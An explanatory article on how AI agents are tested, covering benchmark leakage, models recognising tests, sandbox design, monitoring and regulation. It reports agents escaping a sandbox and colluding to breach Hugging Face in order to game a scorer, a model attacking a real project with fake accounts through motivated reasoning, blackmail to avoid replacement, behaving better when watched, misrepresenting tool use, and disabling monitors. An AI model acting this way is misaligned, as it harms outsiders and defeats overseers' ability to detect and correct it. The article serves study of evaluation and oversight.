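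That share amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score was already within three points of that limit. But some models were passing problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not. It knew about the parameter from the project's later release notes.

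Models learn from public code, and these problems and their solutions were public. OpenAI used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini could reproduce a fix, down to the line numbers, from the problem's ID alone.

A model memorizing past bug repairs is worse than a carmaker tuning its brakes to a published test. A car tuned to stop for a child dummy will still stop for many real children, but remembering how someone repaired a particular bug only helps the model repair that bug, which has already been fixed.

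OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that solved every sound task would score about 70%, and would have to pass a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault they named was that the tests accept incomplete work, which makes the task too easy. Even a model that passed these and every sound task would score only 75.3%. The remaining five points must have come from tasks with hidden or misleading requirements, which a model could pass only by guessing well or remembering the answer.

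The flaws in both tests come from the way people write software. Programmers write tests to check the change they have just made, often after a long discussion, not to grade someone who has read only the first message. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It points to its own GDPval, for which experts in various occupations write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This avoids leaks and lets a good but unexpected solution pass, but it is expensive, and outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the tasks secret.

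Other tests have become too easy. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the adapted set-up by early September. A successor, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Henry de Zoete, who heads the AI Security Institute, had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer" than it did.

A solved test can still be useful. Car safety authorities keep running tests that most car models pass, because the next one might fail. Similarly, developers can rerun the test based on the Hugging Face incident on every new release, and governments can use The Last Ones to see when cheaper AI models match the leading ones. Both uses depend on the tasks measuring the right thing and the answers not having leaked.

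Some testers now evaluate models on real work. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre, warned that "evaluation in synthetic environments gives a limited understanding of real-world use". The government had held weekly sessions in which specialists used leading models to look for security flaws in its public code. The models could not have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them, and the government could fix any flaws found. But nobody knew how many flaws the code contained, so a week with few discoveries could mean a weak model or good code.

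## Do AI agents behave in tests as they do in live use?

AI agents don't always behave in tests as they do in live use, and testers often can't tell how big the difference is. Many language models can tell a test from ordinary work, and some behave better when they recognize a test. Models can also mistake something real for part of a test. In July 2026, a model in a British government test attacked a real software project while describing the person who ran the project as part of the exercise.

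Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests. A language model needs no such software because it learns what tests look like from its training text, which includes published tests and papers about them.

### How often models recognise a test

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark. Agent tests are probably easier to spot because a long run contains more invented files, people and companies that could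 look wrong.

These scores measure a model's ability to recognise tests, which differs from its propensity to do so unprompted. A model may correctly say whether a transcript comes from a test when asked, yet never consider the question while working. Researchers usually estimate propensity by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this undercounts because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* also shows that the ability scores depend on how the question is worded and which model generated the transcript.

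*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models, rather than what they write. It scored above 0.7 on all six. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about the difference, but the models may not use it.

In a large OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 transcripts of the model at work and asked whether each came from a test. They also measured how often the model's original reasoning mentioned an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

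| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% |

The model's reasoning suggests that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Testers can remove those clues easily, but others are harder to find. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in a sandbox had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures against such discoveries.

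### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in fictional companies where they could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the scenario was real. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was a test.

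The difference is large, but it is only a correlation, because the model sorted the runs itself. More careful reasoning might make the model more likely to notice a contrived plot and less likely to blackmail. To show that recognition causes better behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping everything else the same.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell about 30-fold, but the models often realised they were being tested, according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, they found that being aware of the test reduced covert actions and being unaware increased them. Some of the 30-fold improvement may therefore disappear in live use.

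Interventions like this are harder than they sound because a model may not believe a tester who says a situation is real, or may believe the tester but not act on that belief.

### The incident at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem by accident when it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. At the time, AISI deliberately tested cyber capability with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people or organisations.

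In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The institute's researchers then replayed the run with simulated tools and no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). An agent on a long task periodically summarises what it has done and continues from the summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to the summary from just before the attack, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the network was the real internet.

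Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, including all 25 with the full set of edits. But the edits did change its answers, and with about four in place, it usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A tester who had only interviewed the model would have misjudged what it would do.

An explicit ban worked much better than facts. When the team added a section headed "do not attack", the model attacked in three of 25 runs. That's still a poor result for a direct order, though developers would normally put such an order in the agent's main instructions, where the model might follow it more often.

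Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers have one. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. Every argument the team classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but it lacked access to the training details needed to confirm this.

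To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the team ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges, several times each. It counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
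| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs reached a length limit before finishing.

### Why the improvement is hard to interpret

The newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may attack less because their training improved, or because they recognise the test and would behave worse elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree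 about which explanation matters more.

Repeating the replay doesn't show whether a model has good values or behaves well because it knows someone is watching, since both would produce the same record. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but when the researchers read its reasoning, they found more signs that it suspected an alignment test.

A model that concludes its surroundings are fake may instead see an attack as harmless, in which case the test will overstate how badly the model behaves in live use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may be too high. The attacks still went beyond its assigned task, which counts against the model whether or not the outsider was real.

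Testers can't simply excuse such behaviour, because models also mistake real surroundings for simulations. OpenAI found that one model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. The instructions gave these models a better excuse than Mythos 5 had, but did not make the break-ins any less harmful to the systems' owners.

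When Anthropic replayed one of its incidents in simulation, newer models did harm less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. This is encouraging if the models can reliably tell what is simulated, but evidence from Mythos 5 shows that their judgement can be biased towards whatever conclusion lets them continue the task.

### Good scores that don't carry over

A model can also do well in a test without recognising that it is being tested, if its training covered only cases like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) by training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas similar to those in a test where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

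Training the model only on examples of good behavior reduced its rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%. But training directly on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. This was much like strengthening a car only on the side that IIHS crashed, except that the developers could also no longer use the test to detect the remaining weakness.

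The team got the same improvement on the test by training on a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, and the model also did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues were assessing their own company's methods, but they had little reason to invent their finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, behaved worse in unfamiliar situations than later models.

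### What a clean record can show

Opus 5.5 attempted no attack in 300 runs. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless miles, its true rate of attempted attacks in such scenarios is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that the runs are independent, but these were 100 scenarios run three times each. If repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, the 300 runs would count as only 100, and the limit would be 3%.

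An agent that handles a million tasks a day could fail 10,000 of them and still be within a 1% limit on its failure rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. Those would cost $300,000 at 10 cents each, but about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy network.

Test recognition makes matters much worse. Suppose that an agent recognises a share *r* of its test runs and always behaves well in those. In the others, it fails at its live rate, *f*. Its failure rate in the test is then (1 − *r*)*f*, so *n* clean runs show only that

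*f* ≤ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

Here is what 300 clean runs would show for different values of *r*:

| Share of test runs recognised | Upper limit on the live failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

In the last row, the agent might fail every time in live use and still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. If it recognises every test, no number of runs can reveal those failures.

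The tester also doesn't know *r*. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming tests, and using that value for *r* would put the limit at 1.4% after 300 clean runs. When asked, the model identified 99.99% of them as tests, and with that value the tester would learn nothing from the runs. The relevant figure is how often recognition changes the outcome. Counting remarks in the reasoning can miss some of those cases, and asking the model directly includes runs in which it might never have considered whether it was being tested.

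Even a model that never recognised a test could fail more often in live use, because customers give it tasks and permissions that the testers didn't include. The formula covers only one of the ways tests and live use can differ.

### Realistic scenarios and hidden variations

One remedy is to make tests more like real work. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) presented a set-up whose runs the tested models couldn't reliably tell from real deployment data. By the autumn, UK AISI had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident because the model too often recognised the simulation. A test that seems realistic to one generation of models can evidently be recognised by the next, so testers should measure recognition again with each new model and publish the result next to the score.

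To help with narrow fit, a tester could keep a private set of scenarios and change one feature at a time, as Euro NCAP does when it randomly picks a robustness layer. For an agent, the feature might be the stated purpose of the work, the apparent owner of a system or the wording of a rule. For example, if an agent did noticeably worse work when told that its code was for safety research, the tester would have found a problem without working out what the model believed. Kutasov's separate audits similarly covered situations that the training had not imitated.

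Even if a scenario has been kept secret, a model can still recognise it as a test. If the model recognises every variation as a test, it may behave equally well in all of them.

### Tests built from real usage

OpenAI builds tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed details that could identify users and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misconduct. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% of real conversations it labelled that way.

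The method also gives a forecast that the company can check after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases where the rate of some misconduct changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. Predictions based on OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts were right seven times, about as often as random guesses would be.

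On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better for the rates that changed most. The worst forecast was for how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can fix.

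Agents are harder to replay because their actions change what happens next. If a new agent deletes a file that the old one kept, the rest of the recorded session no longer applies. Letting the new agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. To replay 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the team had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses and some read-only services, its imitation was good enough that a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. A stronger judge might still see the difference.

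Replaying past conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To find such failures, testers still need to construct dangerous situations, even though models recognise these tests more easily than replays. Testers also can't learn from past conversations what people will ask once a more capable agent is available.

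A further problem for outside testers is that they don't have the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful for chatbots. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well for agents, whose sessions contain companies' private files.

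### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new agent to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use that summer, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, started monitoring whole sessions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

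A carmaker that finds a fault after launch may have to recall cars from thousands of owners, but an AI company can usually switch an agent off within minutes. Early users also provide evidence that a test can't. If 500 employees each give the agent ten tasks a day for 20 working days, it will have done 100,000 real tasks. If none leads to a serious failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate at no more than 3 in 100,000, and this estimate needs no correction for differences between test and live use.

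That works only if someone notices the failures. People will notice if an agent deletes a database, but it could do poor work through all 100,000 tasks without anyone realizing. An AI company's employees are also unusual customers because they know the product's weaknesses and can ask the people who built it for help. If the next group connects the agent to a payroll system, which no employee had done, the earlier 100,000 tasks provide little evidence about what it will do there.

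## How is the test itself kept safe?

Vehicle laboratories protect people and equipment by using soft targets and robots that can brake if the car doesn't, and they keep a list of cases they don't normally stage. Testers of AI agents rely mostly on the sandbox. In July 2026, the sandbox failed to contain OpenAI agents taking a hacking test, and they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

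### Safety on the track

The test driver's first protection is a soft target. In junction tests with a dummy motorcycle, Euro NCAP also lets the laboratory program the robot to brake. If the car's own system hasn't reacted, the robot brakes at the last point where full braking would still keep the car out of the motorcycle's path. The laboratory can also have the robot brake if the car has reacted but its sideways distance from the motorcycle falls below 30 cm.

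The robot's late braking hardly affects the score, because these scenarios give no credit for merely slowing down, and a car that hasn't reacted by the last possible moment has already failed. The child test does give partial credit for slowing down, so a robot that braked would spoil the measurement. In the warning tests with a pedestrian or cyclist ahead, Euro NCAP similarly lets the driver end the run by swerving or braking 1.5 seconds before impact, because by then it is too late for a warning to count.

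Euro NCAP leaves some cases, which it calls corner cases, out of routine track testing because they are too fast for the platforms that carry the targets or because a run might still injure staff or damage the car and equipment.

| Scenario | Cases left out |
|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | Target faster than 100 km/h |
| Motorcycle ahead brakes suddenly | Target faster than 80 km/h |
| Car or motorcycle crosses at a junction, or comes the other way during a turn | Target faster than 60 km/h |
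| Oncoming car in the test car's lane | All |

In the fastest head-on case, the two vehicles approach each other at a combined 200 km/h. Counting the cells in the protocol's grids gives 126 corner cases out of roughly 900, 64 of them in the two head-on scenarios.

When a maker claims points for corner cases, Euro NCAP randomly picks some of them, and the maker must supply simulations or data from its own track tests for those cases. If it uses simulation, it must also simulate the ordinary cases in the same scenario, and the laboratory can compare some of these with real runs. This comparison isn't possible for the head-on scenarios, where the crashes would be worst, because they have no ordinary cases. However, Euro NCAP reserves the right to run any corner case itself.

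### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

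Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that couldn't be done with the flaw they were supposed to exploit. They soon worked out the hidden codes by other means but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

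The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test never checked how an agent had found the code, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's first statement in July said the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and Hugging Face thought so too. METR's account of the motive is probably better, because its investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. But three people had only six days at OpenAI's offices to review this material, and they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any important removals.

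Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others read the messages and refused to take part.

### What it cost

The agents got into five customer datasets that were apparently related to test material, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). They also reached internal credentials, a database and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models and datasets. The damage was therefore limited, but agents with that much access could have done far more if they had been pursuing something other than a test score.

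The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI (2026) adds that they used four accounts on four other services. According to Forlini (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious the agent's behavior was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, more than a week after the attack began. By then Hugging Face had found the intruders and announced the break-in.

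### Leaving the sandbox by doing well

A car's braking software can't affect the test track's fence or the robot, and better braking makes the car safer to test. In a hacking test, however, the sandbox that contains the agent is also software, and the test measures how well the agent can break software. The better the agent is, the less the tester can rely on the sandbox. The tester also has to choose the sandbox before the test shows how good the agent is. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

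A help desk agent has much less reason to attack its surroundings than some other agents do. But it may run on the same model as they do, in which case it would also have the skill to attack if a task goes wrong.

Containment is even harder when many agents run at once. A laboratory drives one car at a dummy, and that run doesn't help the next car. METR found that the ExploitGym agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A sandbox that would contain one agent for a week may therefore fail with a thousand agents that share what they learn.

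Some agents reach the outside world without any such skill. OpenAI (2026) describes a mistake at Irregular, a security company, similar to the one behind the Anthropic break-ins discussed earlier. Irregular had accidentally connected a test to the internet that was supposed to be offline. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real one. Better sandboxes won't prevent this kind of accident unless somebody checks the connections before each test, much as a track's staff would check that the gate is shut.

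### Realism against containment

Testers could cut every connection, but they would often learn less, because real attackers download tools and look things up, and ordinary coding agents install software and read documentation. The UK AI Security Institute left its agents connected to the live internet for this reason, which is how one of them could reach the stranger's software project described earlier. Testers can instead build copies of the outside services, but good copies take months to make, and an agent may recognise poor ones as part of a test.

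Safeguards create a similar problem. OpenAI had run the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Those protections would probably have prevented most of the trouble in July, but the test would then not have measured the most the models could do.

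Monitoring avoids much of this conflict. Like the robot that brakes only once the car has failed, a monitor can leave the agent alone until it goes out of bounds and then stop the run. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't use any of them on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Failing to use monitors is much harder to defend than switching off the filters, because watching the agents wouldn't have changed what the test measured.

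OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports the company's estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. At that rate, it would add only about $34 to the $168 median cost of a run on the Zero Energy network.

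For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack took days, but it may not be for quicker agents, and the company wants to make the shutdown automatic. Unlike a car, which can't switch off the braking robot, an agent can also attack the software that monitors it. As California's attorney general points out, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

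Testers could also remove some of the temptation. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Euro NCAP doesn't run cells in which the carmaker predicts red, but dropping every unsolved AI task would be a mistake, because the first model to solve one shows a new capability. OpenAI's plan to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely seems better, as long as the models don't learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

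It would make sense to treat the most dangerous agent tests like corner cases, running them only in a fully sealed network and accepting less realistic results. Testers would also need a counterpart to Euro NCAP's checks of simulations against track runs. They could perhaps run harmless tasks both in the sealed network and with live connections to measure how much the sealing changes an agent's performance.

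### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. The state argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices.

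According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair business practices law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, would owe a total of $400,000. The court may count violations differently, but an order on how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the fines.

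*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's team saw one agent break the rules in May, which supports his claim but falls far short of showing that 700 agents would attack another company. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but if the laboratories had identified the problem before July, the attack was more foreseeable.

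The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after joining a group of states that had written to the company demanding an explanation.

### Does EU law cover a test?

The European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into three other organisations during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In a second round of questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The second replies arrived on 24 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

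Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings and might decide that month or in January. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the replies. It has not found either company in breach. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

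The companies may have a strong defence, because the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to them. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened here because Hugging Face has European customers. Bloomberg's report suggests the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

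The official's reading makes sense as policy. A research exemption lets companies experiment without every trial being regulated, and that reason no longer holds when the experiment reaches people who never agreed to take part. The reading is less certain as law, particularly for OpenAI, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that the company never intended to sell.

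## Who can require or run tests of AI agents?

No law in the United States or the European Union sets a test that a general-purpose AI agent must pass before release. California requires large developers to publish how they assess the risks of their models, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Commission can inspect models and keep them off the market. Private groups publish grades. These arrangements roughly correspond to self-certification, type approval and ratings for cars, respectively, but the differences are large.

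### Developers' own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles the most serious risks. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, according to a California Legislature analysis. The report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's frameworks and reports as identical to California's. New York is setting up an office within its financial regulator to enforce the RAISE Act.

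US carmakers also certify their own products, but they must meet a common federal standard, and NHTSA does spot checks. An AI developer writes its own standard, so one that promises little can comply easily. Neither state runs its own tests. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state may catch only egregious violations. That seems right for test results that only the developer has seen.

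Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), California's categories include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, both only if they result in death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in wouldn't count as loss of control. It might count under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. If a coding agent deleted a customer's database, that would almost certainly not count. These reports therefore won't give testers the equivalent of police crash records.

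Illinois has gone further with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also includes rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to BillTrack50. A compliance audit can show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether they were the right tests. It is closer to the UN's audits of safety management at driverless-car companies than to a track test. It also requires auditors who understand the subject, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has about a year and a half to build that expertise.

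### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to general-purpose models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The Commission says developers must also tell it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators are doing. This is useful because a company that hosts its own model can normally record every test question. Euro NCAP gets a similar benefit when it buys a car anonymously from a dealer.

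The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, but a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. Excluding everyone with such a contract might leave few qualified people, since outside evaluators often need a developer's cooperation to do their work.

Carmakers need type approval before the first sale, but an AI developer can release its model unless the European Commission intervenes. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, and the Act sets no pass mark for deciding this. A type-approval authority examines the whole car, whereas the Commission's powers apply to the model's provider, and a customer or another company may have supplied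 the agent's tools and permissions.

Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judges the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

### Grades for models

The closest thing to a star rating is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It grades models from "poor" to "excellent" by their responses to hazardous prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers can't train on them, according to *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*.

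MLCommons published a trial version of its AI safety benchmark in 2024, in which most grades depended on how a model compared with the best small public models. According to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), a model was "high risk" if its risk was at least four times that of those models, and "moderate-high" at two to four times. Only the best grade had a fixed threshold, set at unsafe responses to 0.1% of prompts.

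Suppose the reference models respond unsafely to 2% of prompts and another model to 5%. That model is rated moderate-high risk. If better reference models respond unsafely to only 1%, the same model is rated high risk without having changed. Euro NCAP also makes its tests harder over time, but a buyer can look up what a car had to do in any year. With a relative grade, the buyer also needs to know how the reference models performed.

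The larger problem is that AILuminate grades what a model writes, but an agent can do harm while writing acceptable messages. A good grade for a chatbot is weak evidence that the same model, acting as an agent, will stay out of a live database when someone gives it the password.

### Who tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release, in some cases with their safeguards switched off, but developers give it this access voluntarily. Its access can also depend on another government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, then dropped the request in October.

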